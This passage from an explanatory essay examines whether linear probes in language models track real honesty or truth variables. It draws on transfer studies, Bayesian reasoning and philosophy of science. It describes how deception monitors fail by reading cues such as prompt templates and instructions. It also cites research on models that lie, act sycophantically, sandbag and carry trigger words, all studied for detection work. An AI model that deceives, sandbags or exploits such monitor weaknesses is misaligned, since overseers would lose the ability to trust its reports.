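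The 0.28 depends on the choice of labels. If the researchers had labelled the expectation-inverted statements by literal truth, the same fit would have given the opposite weights and an AUROC of about 0.72. Under the labels they chose, a probe that tracked literal truth would score 0 on the expectation-inverted set, while one that tracked whether the statement did what the user asked would score 1. The near-chance score of about 0.55 is therefore also ambiguous, because it could come from a mixture of the two. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* found that many existing probes track compliance with instructions.

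Ying and colleagues then fitted one probe on all ten domains together. It did well on every domain, about as well as the best of the separate probes. They take this to confirm that general directions exist and that the separate fits had failed to find them. But the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth, because a probe that did would rank the expectation-inverted set backwards. It may be detecting something like honesty relative to what the situation calls for, or a mixture of several things.

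### Is a sycophantic answer a lie?

A model that changes its answer when an expert disagrees may have been persuaded, in which case an honesty probe would be right not to flag it. Llama changed its answer on 8.5 per cent of the questions, and did so more often when it was less confident, which would be expected if persuasion caused some of the changes. Transfer to sycophancy remained low when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, but an expert can also persuade a model to abandon a correct answer.

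In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) argues that models do register the error. Pandey studied attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, in twelve open models. Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and separately by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40 and 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings. On a Gemma model, probes transferred between the two tasks with an AUROC of 0.83.

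This is much higher than Ying and colleagues' figure, but the tests differ. Pandey's probes are applied at the end of the prompt and only have to detect that the user is wrong, while Ying and colleagues' probes are applied to the answer and have to detect that the model has abandoned its own view. Pandey also points out that the same heads can write different directions for different tasks. A probe might therefore fail to transfer between tasks that use many of the same heads.

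### Comparing probes by their scores

Ordinary cosine similarity can be misleading in a space with thousands of dimensions. Two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, so they point in almost opposite directions. But if the second entry of the activation vector is the same for every test example, it only adds the same constant to all of a probe's scores, and the two probes rank the examples identically.

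Ying and colleagues therefore use Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes into account how the activations vary:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Directions in which the activations hardly vary contribute little. This matters a great deal for Llama-3.3-70B, because its activations have 8,192 entries but vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in these data.

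The new measure explained 98 per cent of the variance in AUROC across pairs of domains (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity. Much of this close fit follows from the formula rather than from how models represent truth. The formula divides the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test data by the product of the scores' standard deviations, which gives the correlation between the scores. If a probe fitted on domain B sorts B almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate closely with its scores must sort B well too. Ying and colleagues found nearly the same relationship in simulated data that involved no language model.

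The measure weakens the argument from geometry, because two probes with a low ordinary cosine similarity may still give similar scores. It doesn't explain away the failed transfers, which Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues measured directly. An auditor also can't use it to predict whether a probe will work on coding reports, because calculating it requires a second probe fitted on labelled coding reports.

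### Separating general from specific directions

To look for both kinds of direction, Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure based on removing directions one at a time. In the first stage, they fit a probe on all the domains and scale its direction v to length 1. They then remove that direction from every activation a:

a′ = a − (v·a)v

The old probe now gives every example the same score, so a new probe has to use a different direction. The researchers fit another probe on what is left, remove its direction, and repeat. The first direction classified 85 to 100 per cent of examples correctly, depending on the domain, and the next few also worked across domains.

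Before the second stage, they also remove directions that work for smaller groups of domains. They then fit probes on one domain at a time. The resulting directions are accurate on their own domain but mostly near chance on the others. A model can therefore contain information about truth that is useful in only one domain, even when an ordinary probe fitted on that domain transfers well.

A second experiment found directions between these extremes. The researchers used LEACE, a method that changes activations so that a linear probe can no longer recover a chosen property. They erased the information about one type of truth, such as fictional truth, and refitted the probes on the other domains. Each refitted probe still worked on its own domain, but it transferred well to some domains and failed on others. When the researchers modelled this pattern as a set of overlapping directions, the most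 important ones were shared by three to six domains. This result fits poorly with both the view that there is one truth direction and the view that every domain has its own.

### The effect of post-training

Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues found that post-training moved sycophantic lying further from other kinds of falsehood. In the base versions of two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, probes fitted on factual, logical and fictional statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophancy. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. The probes' directions also became less similar.

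Two Qwen models showed the same change only when the researchers fitted the probes with a much stronger penalty on large weights, so the result depends partly on the fitting method. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models, but they did not test whether it causes the sycophancy.

If this is right, poor transfer in a chat model doesn't mean the model never had a more widely shared direction. Even in the base models, though, the link was weak. The result also suggests that an auditor's probe that works today could fail after further training, if that training separates two kinds of lying that the probe currently detects together.

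### Could the joint probe be a mixture?

The main objection to Ying and colleagues' argument is that they never tested the joint probe on a new domain. They used cross-validation, so the test examples were new, but the probe had been trained on other examples from the same domain.

A joint probe can pass this test even if the model has no general variable. If we remove the first entry from the toy model, only the entries for history and arithmetic remain. A probe fitted on either topic is then at chance on the other, but a probe that adds the two entries is perfect on both. For a true statement about history, the sum is 3 + 1 or 3 − 1, and for a false one it is −3 + 1 or −3 − 1. The same holds for arithmetic. On geography, where neither entry depends on truth, the joint probe would be at chance.

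A space with thousands of dimensions has plenty of room for ten separate directions that barely interfere with one another. Ying and colleagues accept that their general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones". They offer this as one explanation for why steering along the general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along most of the specific ones slightly improved them.

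Azizian and colleagues' results suggest that such mixtures occur. A joint probe fitted on all seven tasks did only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. But adding up the weights of the separate probes worked about as well as the joint probe, as we would expect if the joint probe were a sum of nearly unrelated parts.

They also fitted a probe on six of the tasks and tested it on the seventh, which Ying and colleagues did not do. Performance dropped substantially whichever task was left out. They then combined the six separate directions, allowing any weights and choosing them using labelled examples from the seventh task, but the result still didn't match a probe fitted directly on that task. A more flexible detector, made of 16 small neural networks and a component that chose between them, did no better than the linear probe when both were trained on the same six tasks.

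### What leaving out a domain can show

The toy model shows why this test is informative. Suppose there are many subjects, each with its own entry, and a general entry that tracks truth in all of them. A difference-of-means probe fitted on n subjects of equal size gives the general entry a weight of 2, because true and false statements differ by 2 on that entry in every subject. It gives each subject's own entry a weight of only 6/n, because that entry separates true from false in only one of the n subjects. Adding subjects therefore increases the general entry's weight relative to each of the others. The AUROC on a subject left out of the fit rises from 0.75 after fitting on one subject to about 0.92 after fitting on nine. Without the general entry, it stays at 0.5 however many subjects we add.

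Evidence is mixed on whether training on more data sets improves transfer. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining more data sets didn't help their fine-tuned lie detectors with kinds of lie left out of training. But Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, whose probes, fitted on more than 40 varied data sets, transferred well to new tasks. Six tasks may be too few. Which domains are included may also matter more than how many, since a probe trained on forty data sets that share the same misleading cue won't learn to ignore it.

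*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* supports this second explanation. Its new linear probe was trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction. The probe passed a test in which earlier examples made the false answer more likely than the true one, and another in which the model played a character who privately believed something false. Each of the eight older probes failed at least one of the study's three tests of this kind.

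### Other attempts to recover a general direction

**Writing styles.** In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on ordinary text but did much worse when the writing style changed. After Kumar added several styles to the fitting data, the average AUROC on styles the probes hadn't seen was 0.979 to 0.983. The original failure therefore came from narrow fitting data, not from a lack of usable information in the model. But a new style is a smaller change than a new kind of deception, and transfer between Kumar's deception data sets still failed.

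Kumar also rejects the idea that deception lies along a single direction, because one principal component gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, while five or more recovered the signal. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the activations vary along them. But a linear probe that uses five components still combines them into one direction, so this result doesn't rule out a single direction. It shows only that the probe's direction isn't the one along which the activations vary most. The failure to transfer between data sets is better evidence against a universal direction.

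*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* tests whether a probe fitted on role-playing transfers better when it uses only some components of the role-playing activations. From the top 100 components, the researchers added one at a time to the probe, each time choosing the one that most improved results on the target data, but they fitted the weights on role-playing data alone. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on one insider-trading test, and with about 14 it rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging.

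The activations therefore contained directions that worked in both settings, but the ordinary fit had not found them. However, the search needed labelled examples from the target, and it selected largely different components for different targets, with only five components appearing in more than one selection. This is good evidence that pairs of domains overlap, but weak evidence that one direction works for all of them.

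The researchers also tried to choose components without any target data. They gave a language model the role-playing examples that scored highest and lowest on each component. The model described what each component seemed to represent and rated how likely the component was to generalise. A probe using the 19 components with the best ratings scored 0.881 on insider trading, closing 78 per cent of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search that used target labels. On sandbagging it scored 0.662, closing 25 per cent of the gap. An auditor could use this method on coding reports, but it is hard to tell from these two results how much it would help.

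**Personas.** In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked for general directions in the characters a model can play. They had Llama models answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, along with a default assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the main directions along which the characters differed. Then they fitted probes using only the first three of these directions.

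These probes transferred better than ordinary ones between most pairs of the five deception data sets, especially where ordinary probes had done badly. They sometimes did worse on the data set they were fitted on, perhaps because they could no longer use cues specific to it. A similar method also helped with sycophancy, but the sycophancy data sets fell into two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Combining deceptive and sycophantic characters improved many transfers between the two behaviours. The models were small (3 and 8 billion parameters), and several of the test sets had only 22 to 40 examples, so individual scores are imprecise.

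### What failure rules out

If a probe fails on new data and the labels are right, the probe doesn't read a variable that tracks the concept in both settings, even if its results on familiar data suggested that it did. The model may still have such a variable. The probe may have been fitted to a stronger cue that tracks the concept only in the familiar data, the researcher may have probed the wrong layer, or the variable may be one that no linear probe can read.

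If realists explained away every failure in these ways, no result could count against their view. Failure is stronger evidence against a general variable when the fitting data cover many different domains, when probes fitted directly on the left-out domain succeed, and when the result holds across layers. Azizian and colleagues' experiment comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. They fitted on six tasks at a time, tried two depths and two token positions, and got similar results on three models. This is real evidence against one linear variable for correct answers in models of up to 8 billion parameters, but much weaker evidence about whether a larger model has a general variable for lying.

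A general direction is useful to the auditor only if someone can find it without labelled coding reports. Ying and colleagues recommend fitting the probe on data that are as varied as possible, but accept that it may still miss new kinds of deception. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) recommends separate probes for the kinds of deception an organisation expects to face. An auditor could do both, and could also leave each known kind of lie out of the joint probe's training data in turn to see how much the probe depends on examples of that kind.

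More cautious thresholds are a poor remedy for failure on new data. Azizian and colleagues tried a method designed to keep a probe from accepting more than 30 per cent of wrong answers on a task it wasn't fitted on. The method reduced the rate to 9 per cent on average, but the probe then recognised only 24 per cent of the correct answers.

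## Does success on new data show that the concept is real?

A probe can fail on new data even if the model has a general variable for the concept, but success might seem to establish that it has one. If an honesty probe fitted on role-playing also works on insider trading, sandbagging and a dozen other data sets, a realist will say that this could hardly happen unless the probe had found something in the model. The realist borrows this reasoning from the philosophy of science, where it is used to defend belief in things nobody can see, such as electrons. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* treats it as an open question when a direction captures a stable concept rather than a correlation that depends on context.

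### The no-miracles argument

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that realism about science is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". We should expect our best theories to make successful predictions if they are at least roughly true and the unseen things they describe exist, but their success would be an enormous coincidence if they were badly wrong.

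In *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, Musgrave treats this as an inference to the best explanation. He argues that if a hypothesis explains a fact, and no available rival explains it as well, it is reasonable to believe the hypothesis, though it may turn out to be false.

Only some successes call for such an explanation. Musgrave imagines a scientist who guesses that one quantity, P, depends linearly on another, Q. She measures P = 3 when Q = 0 and P = 10 when Q = 1, and concludes that P = 7Q + 3. The formula unsurprisingly fits both measurements, since she used them to build it. But if she then measured P at Q = 5 and found 38, as the formula predicts, the match would need explaining.

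A probe's success on the data used to fit it is little evidence that the concept is real inside the model. Each activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe fitted to a few hundred examples with no penalty on large weights can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the researcher assigns the labels at random.

Philosophers call a fact "use-novel" for a theory if nobody used it to build the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes John Worrall's account of why this matters. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it forms bright and dark bands. Assuming that light is a wave, a scientist can use the bands to calculate the wavelength of sodium light, but doing so provides no evidence that light is a wave. Similarly, if a model has an honesty direction, the data used to fit a probe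 can indicate which direction it is, but fitting the probe doesn't show that the model has one.

Novelty alone isn't enough, because a probe that relies on a misleading cue will usually do well on held-out examples, even though they are use-novel. Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which the encyclopedia also covers, is closer to what an auditor needs. A test is severe if the hypothesis would probably fail it if the hypothesis were false. Data from a new source provide a severe test only if a probe that had learned the wrong thing would probably fail on them.

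### Versions for neural networks

In 2024, the philosophers Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel applied the argument to AI systems that scientists use to make predictions. Their main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Theories can be true or false, but it is less clear that anything inside a network can be, so they ask whether the network represents its subject accurately. The argument is that AlphaFold 2's success is likely if it represents proteins accurately, and very unlikely if it systematically misrepresents their geometry. They claim only that this argument is as good as the traditional one, not that it is sound.

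Their conclusion applies to everything the system uses to get from input to output, taken together. They point out that a prediction never comes from a single law, even in physics. So even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a particular concept has its own variable inside the network, let alone its own direction.

*Explaining AI's successes* (2026) replaces this argument with a weaker one, in which predictive success supports only the existence of "quasi-representations", states that would count as representations if they were about something. Its example is GraphCast, an AI system that forecasts the weather. Suppose GraphCast contains a number that rises as a storm strengthens and that increases the wind speeds GraphCast forecasts. Calling this number a representation implies that it is about storms, and philosophers disagree over what could make a machine's state about anything.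 We can call it a quasi-representation without settling that. Even an anti-realist can accept this conclusion, and an auditor could too, because a state that reliably accompanies lying is useful for catching lies whether or not it is "about" honesty.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the no-miracles argument twice, applying it first to the network itself. Networks make accurate predictions about inputs that weren't in their training data, which would be miraculous if their representations and computations didn't correspond, at least roughly, to things in the world. They infer that a well-trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour in terms of structures it has learned. They call the ideal form of this explanation the "ur-explanation".

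They then apply the argument to a researcher's explanation of the network. Suppose the explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and experiments that change the activations confirm that these are representations. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation didn't roughly match the ur-explanation. They conclude that we should be realists about features, understood as variables in the network's computation. They also conclude that there is only one ur-explanation, but the explanation's success can't establish that, since two different explanations might predict the activations equally well.

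This second use is closer to what a realist about probes needs, but a probe explains far less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example of a good explanation, a step-by-step account of the algorithm a network uses to do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock). A probe reads one property at one layer and doesn't predict the other activations. A network's success also doesn't show whether honesty corresponds to a neuron, a direction, an item in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary or a component of a circuit. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers call all of these "features".

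### Building a version for probes

None of these arguments is about probes. For an honesty probe, the argument would need three premises:

1. The probe was fitted on one source of examples and, without refitting, ranks examples from a different source well.
2. If the probe reads a variable that tracks honesty in both sources, this success is likely.
3. If the probe doesn't read such a variable, this success is very unlikely.

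The conclusion would be that the probe probably reads a variable that tracks honesty in both sources.

We can check the first premise by measurement, and for deception probes it holds for only some pairs of data sets. The second premise is plausible but not certain, because some labels in the new data may be wrong, or other differences between the examples may obscure the variable.

The third premise is the weak one. It is hard in physics to invent a badly wrong theory that makes precise, correct predictions, but rival explanations for a probe's success are easy to find, because any cue that correlates with the label in both sources would provide one. Musgrave's form of the argument requires that no available rival explain the success as well, but such a cue would often explain it equally well.

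Researchers may also fail to look for other explanations for a probe's success. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns that people who fit a probe to a concept they have chosen are prone to confirmation bias and may be too confident that the probe captures it. Calling something an "honesty probe" before testing it makes these errors more likely.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion covers only the sources tested. Musgrave gives the example of "All swans are white". This is false, because there are black swans in Australasia, but it serves birdwatchers in Europe well. The narrower claim that all European swans are white is true, and it is enough to explain their success. Similarly, a variable that tracks honesty in role-playing and insider trading would completely explain a probe's success on both, even if it were unrelated to honesty in coding reports. It also wouldn't follow that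 the model uses the variable. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that, in two small models, the features that produce a probe's score mostly differ from those that drive the model's output.

### How much one success should count

Bayes' theorem shows how far a success should change the auditor's mind. Let H be the hypothesis that the probe tracks honesty, and C the hypothesis that it tracks a cue that happened to mark the dishonest examples in the fitting data. If these are the only possibilities, then

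P(H | pass) = P(H) · P(pass | H) / [P(H) · P(pass | H) + P(C) · P(pass | C)]

Here "pass" means reaching an AUROC that the auditor chose in advance, such as 0.9. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability of 0.2 for H and 0.8 for C. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The auditor has two new data sets. One contains the same cue as the fitting data. The other breaks the link between the cue and honesty, for instance by including the cue equally often in honest and dishonest examples.

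| New data set | Chance of passing if the probe tracks honesty | Chance of passing if it tracks the cue | Probability of H after a pass | Probability of H after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the cue | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Breaks the cue | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The calculation is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.48) = 0.25 for a pass on the first data set and 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80 for a pass on the second. An honesty probe is equally likely to pass either test, so the difference comes entirely from how often a cue-reading probe would pass, which the AUROC doesn't measure. An AUROC of 0.91 on the second data set would be much better evidence than an AUROC of 1.000 on the first.

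Suppose the auditor has five data sets that all contain the cue, and the probe passes on every one. If the results were independent, each pass would multiply the odds of H by 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. Five passes would multiply the odds by about 4.2 and raise the probability of H from 0.2 to 0.51.

Further passes on similar data add little evidence because the results aren't independent. A cue-reading probe would fail mainly if its cue didn't carry over to this kind of data, and the first pass largely rules that out. Suppose that after one pass, a cue-reading probe has a 0.95 chance of passing each further test, and an honesty probe has a 0.98 chance. Four more passes then multiply the odds that the probe reads honesty by only (0.98/0.95)⁴, or about 1.13, which raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.27. A single pass on data that breaks the cue would raise it far more.

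### Perfect transfer with a shared template

*Rift* reports six perfect scores for probes transferred between geography, science and history, but all the lies shared a template. The template invited the model to play a fiction game, while the prompts for honest answers were short, direct questions, so a probe that detected only the invitation would have done just as well. The six scores are therefore little more evidence than one would be, and testing forty more subjects with the same template wouldn't help much.

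Testing a probe in a new language removes some cues but not others. A probe fitted on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, even when the honest prompts were padded with neutral filler to match the length of the lying prompts. English vocabulary and prompt length are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the model was still lying on instruction, and it can recognise an instruction to say something false in any of these languages, so the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

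In a stricter test, the researcher changed the template by adding lies from a bluffing game, in which the prompt told the model to make the user believe something false. The researcher then fitted probes on one kind of lie and tested them on the other. Because activations have different numbers of dimensions in different models, the probes' input was each activation's cosine similarity to the activations for 48 neutral prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a family of models and 0.821 between families.

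This is better evidence, because a probe that had learned only the wording of the fiction game should have done much worse. But both games tell the model to say something false. To account for this, we can split the 0.8 probability for cues into 0.5 for the fiction wording and 0.3 for the instruction to say something false. The bluffing game removes the fiction wording but keeps the instruction, so the chances of passing are 0.8 for an honesty probe, 0.05 for a wording probe and 0.6 for an instruction probe. After a pass, the probabilities are 0.44 for honesty, 0.07 for wording and 0.49 for the instruction. The test nearly rules out a wording probe, but an instruction probe is now slightly more likely than an honesty probe.

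Prompt length may also have helped the probes transfer between model families. When the researcher padded the honest prompts with filler, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 survived, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer to and from Phi-3 collapsed or reversed, and one AUROC fell from 0.96 to almost 0. The filler had an unusually large effect on Phi-3's activations, so it isn't clear whether the probe had relied on length or the padding itself caused the failure.

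*Rift* also includes an experiment designed to rule out one particular rival, that a lie detector merely detects wrong answers. The researcher trained GPT-2 models to answer correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger word, and to answer wrongly if it did. A second model, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. The researcher then measured how widely each model's activations spread over different directions, using

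residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

The σs are the singular values of the activations. They measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of directions, from strongest to weakest. A high residual rank means that much of the activity lies outside the eight strongest directions. The residual rank was 2.1 to 2.3 times as high in the triggered models as in the naive liars, although both gave the same wrong answers. The researcher interprets this as a sign of conflict between what a model knows and what it outputs.

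Wrongness can't explain the difference, but the trigger word might. In the smaller GPT-2, residual rank was 0.165 with the trigger, 0.076 when the same model answered honestly without it, and 0.077 for the naive liar, whose prompts also had no trigger. We would expect this pattern if the extra word caused the rise. Residual rank also increases with prompt length. In a separate test on Qwen, the researcher padded the honest prompts to match the length of the prompts for lies. Every lie still had a higher residual rank than its honest counterpart, but the average gap shrank by about a quarter.

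### How common are honesty variables?

All these calculations assume a starting probability of 0.2, but a sceptic may start much lower. If the auditor starts at 0.02, a pass on the data set that breaks the cue raises the probability only to 0.25.

Colin Howson and others object that the no-miracles argument leaves out such starting points. Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, compares this to the mistake doctors make when they diagnose a rare disease from a positive test without considering how rare it is. If true theories are rare enough, most successful theories could be false, even when true theories usually succeed and false ones rarely do. Sprenger calculates that if someone initially gives a theory a 5 per cent chance of being true, its success should make them think it more likely true than false only if false theories succeed less than about 5 per cent of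 the time.

Instrumentalists face this problem too, because Sprenger's calculation is about whether a theory is empirically adequate (gets all observable results right), not whether it is true. An instrumentalist who expects a probe to work in every setting because it worked in five also needs to consider how common it is for a probe to work in every setting.

One reply is to estimate the base rate from the record of a whole field. Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann proposed this for scientific theories, and we can adapt it to probes. If we know how many probes pass a given test, and how often each kind of probe passes, then

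share of honesty probes = (share that pass − pass rate of cue probes) / (pass rate of honesty probes − pass rate of cue probes)

If 30 per cent of all probes pass the test that breaks the cue, the pass rates in the table imply that the share of honesty probes is (0.30 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or about a third. A probe that passes then has an 89 per cent chance of being an honesty probe.

Boge (2018), in *An argument against global no miracles arguments*, doubts that this kind of inference is justified. The paper discusses nuclear physics, where several successful models rest on contradictory assumptions. They can't all be true, so a high rate of success in that field doesn't imply a high rate of truth. Wrong models may therefore pass more often than we assumed in the formula. If cue probes pass 25 per cent of the time instead of 5, the same overall pass rate of 30 per cent implies that only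 9 per cent of probes track honesty, and the chance that a passing probe tracks honesty falls from 89 to 24 per cent.

A researcher can deliberately fit probes to prompt length, template wording or the presence of an instruction, then count how many pass the honesty test. This gives a pass rate only for the cues someone has thought of. Philosophers of physics have no equivalent check, because nobody can produce a random sample of false theories and count how many succeed.

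Sprenger himself replies by considering how many rivals a theory has. If j other theories fit the same data and we have no reason to prefer any of them, the theory starts with a probability of 1/(j + 1). If scientists look for better theories for a long time and don't find any, that is evidence that j is small. Research on probes hasn't reached that point, because recent studies have kept finding new cues, including punctuation, chat formatting and compliance with instructions.

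### Keeping the probes that passed

Bas van Fraassen explained the success of science without appealing to the truth of its theories. Scientists discard theories that fail, so the ones we still have are successful, much as the animals alive today descend from those that survived. Researchers select probes in the same way, by trying various instructions, layers and fitting methods and keeping the probes that transfer to new data.

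Jarrett Leplin replied with an analogy to tennis. The tough selection process explains why Wimbledon finalists are so good, but we need to consider skill and fitness to explain why these particular players are good. Similarly, selection explains why a company's remaining probes have good records, but not why any one of them ranked the new examples correctly.

The reply is right about explanation, but a probe may have passed because of a cue, so the auditor still needs to know which kinds of probe the selection process kept. Suppose a company has 100 probes, of which 20 track honesty and 80 track a cue, and keeps those that pass one test. If the test data contain the cue, it keeps about 16 honesty probes and 48 cue probes. If the test data break the link between the cue and honesty, it keeps about 16 honesty probes and 4 cue probes. Honesty probes make up 25 per cent of those kept in the first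 case and 80 per cent in the second, as in the table. So selection doesn't weaken the evidence, provided that each probe was tested only once and the test was severe.

A further test can also show whether the probes passed by luck. Suppose the company tests its 20 remaining probes on new data that break the cue in another way. If the results are independent, about 13 of the 16 honesty probes should pass, and probably none of the 4 cue probes will. If all 20 had passed the first time by luck, only about one should pass again.

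Realism about a single probe is easier to test than realism about science in general. *The No-Miracles Argument for Realism* objects that working scientists don't accept the kind of explanation realists give when they claim that theories in a mature science are typically approximately true. Whether or not that objection is right, researchers can check the consequences of the claim that a probe tracks honesty. For example, the probe should still succeed on data where cues that nobody had thought of when fitting it no longer go along with honesty.

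### Choosing a layer after seeing the results

If an auditor fits a probe at each of a model's 32 layers, tries them all on the new data and reports only the best result, they have had up to 32 chances to get a good result by luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in a study that compared many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance.

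Suppose that the probes at all 32 layers track honesty or all track a cue, and that the auditor tests them on data that break the cue. If they track the cue and the layers' results are independent, the chance that at least one probe passes is 1 − 0.95³², or 0.81. If they track honesty, at least one is almost certain to pass. A pass by the best layer therefore raises the probability that the probes track honesty only from 0.2 to 0.24, compared with 0.80 if the auditor had chosen that layer in advance. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar results, so there are fewer independent chances. With ten, the probability would be 0.38.

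Reporting the results for every layer solves much of the problem. Under the same assumptions, about 26 of the 32 honesty probes should pass, compared with one or two of the cue probes, so the full list would be much more informative than the best score alone. Researchers can also choose the layer using one new data set and then test that layer's probe once on another.

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, give a more general reason to worry about choices that researchers make after seeing the data. Such choices risk overfitting, which means matching accidental features of the data that won't recur. If we can inspect the competing theories and measure this risk directly, it doesn't matter whether someone predicted the data or built the theory to match them. If we can't, a successful prediction is some evidence that the theory isn't overfitted.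 An auditor who sees only a published score can't measure the risk, so it still matters to them whether the result was predicted.

A lucky choice of layer can't explain the perfect transfer in *Rift*, because the AUROC from geography to science was at least 0.965 at every layer. But the template was also present at every layer, so it could still explain the transfer.

### Real patterns

So far we have distinguished a probe's success from the variable behind it. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", Daniel Dennett suggested a different way to think about what is real.

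For Dennett, a pattern is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing it in full, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture made of 900 black or white dots might show vertical bars, with nine dots in the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. Picking out one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so describing the bars and listing the nine exceptions takes only about 90 bits plus a short description of the bars. If half the dots were wrong at random, describing the bars would save nothing and there would be no pattern. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly define structure as compressibility.

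Dennett also discusses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules. Some groups of cells, called gliders, keep their shape as they move across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can often predict what will happen without working out every cell. Gliders consist only of cells, but Dennett thinks it would be wrong to call them fictions. Patterns in a language model's activations could be real in the same way.

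We can apply this standard to probes. Suppose someone already has the activations for 1,000 answers, half of them honest, and wants to record which ones are honest. Recording this directly takes 1,000 bits. A probe that is 99 per cent accurate reduces this to about 100 bits, which list its ten errors, but the probe has to be recorded too. At eight bits each, its 8,192 weights and a constant take 65,544 bits, so the probe saves space only after about 73,000 answers. Storing the weights more efficiently would lower this number. Even so, a probe that works only on a few thousand examples of one kind saves little or nothing. One that works in many settings can save more because its weights are recorded only once, whereas refitting it for each setting means recording new weights each time.

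On this view, transfer is part of what it means for the honesty variable to be real. A probe's success in five settings may be evidence that the pattern extends to a sixth, but it isn't evidence of some further fact that makes honesty "really" a variable, because there is no such fact beyond how far the pattern extends. Similarly, hot days in June are part of a hot summer and may be evidence that July will be hot too, but they aren't evidence of some hidden heat behind the days.

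Musgrave would object that this gives up the explanation that made the no-miracles argument attractive. In his view, saying that the world behaves as if a theory were true can't explain why the theory's predictions succeed, because it only restates that they do. If an honesty variable is only a pattern of successful prediction, it can't explain that success either. Someone who follows Dennett can accept part of this. Claiming that the pattern exists does more than restate the observed successes, because the claim also covers untested cases. But explaining why the pattern holds would require examining the computation that produces it.

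Dennett's view doesn't make weak tests stronger. The fiction-game template in *Rift* may also create a real pattern in the activations that supports perfect predictions in three subjects. This pattern and the concept's pattern could both be real, but the auditor still needs to know which one the probe follows and how far it extends. Dennett also allows that two people can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and that there may be no fact about which is right. Two probes could both work well in most settings but disagree about answers given in character, without either being the one true honesty probe.

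The view also doesn't specify which predictions count. A probe might rank examples correctly on every data set but not help researchers predict how changing the model's activations would change what it writes. If a concept must also support that kind of prediction to be real, success on new data, however broad, is not enough to show that it is real.

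## Does the model have to use what the probe reads?

A probe could work in every setting anyone tests even if the model never uses what the probe reads. Suppose a model works out whether a statement is true by layer 10 and uses the result to choose its answer. A copy of the result remains in the activations at layer 20, but nothing after that layer depends on it. A probe at layer 20 would still separate true statements from false ones perfectly on every subject the model handles this way. Transfer tests only involve observing activations, so they can show that one way of decoding a concept works on two sources of data, but not that the model itself decodes the concept that way.

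### Harding's three conditions

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses the word in a stricter sense, taken from the philosophy of cognitive science, in which what a model represents helps explain what it does. Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this explanation, we need to know what it would be for BERT to represent a word as a verb. Harding gives three conditions for activations to represent a property:

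- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the model uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

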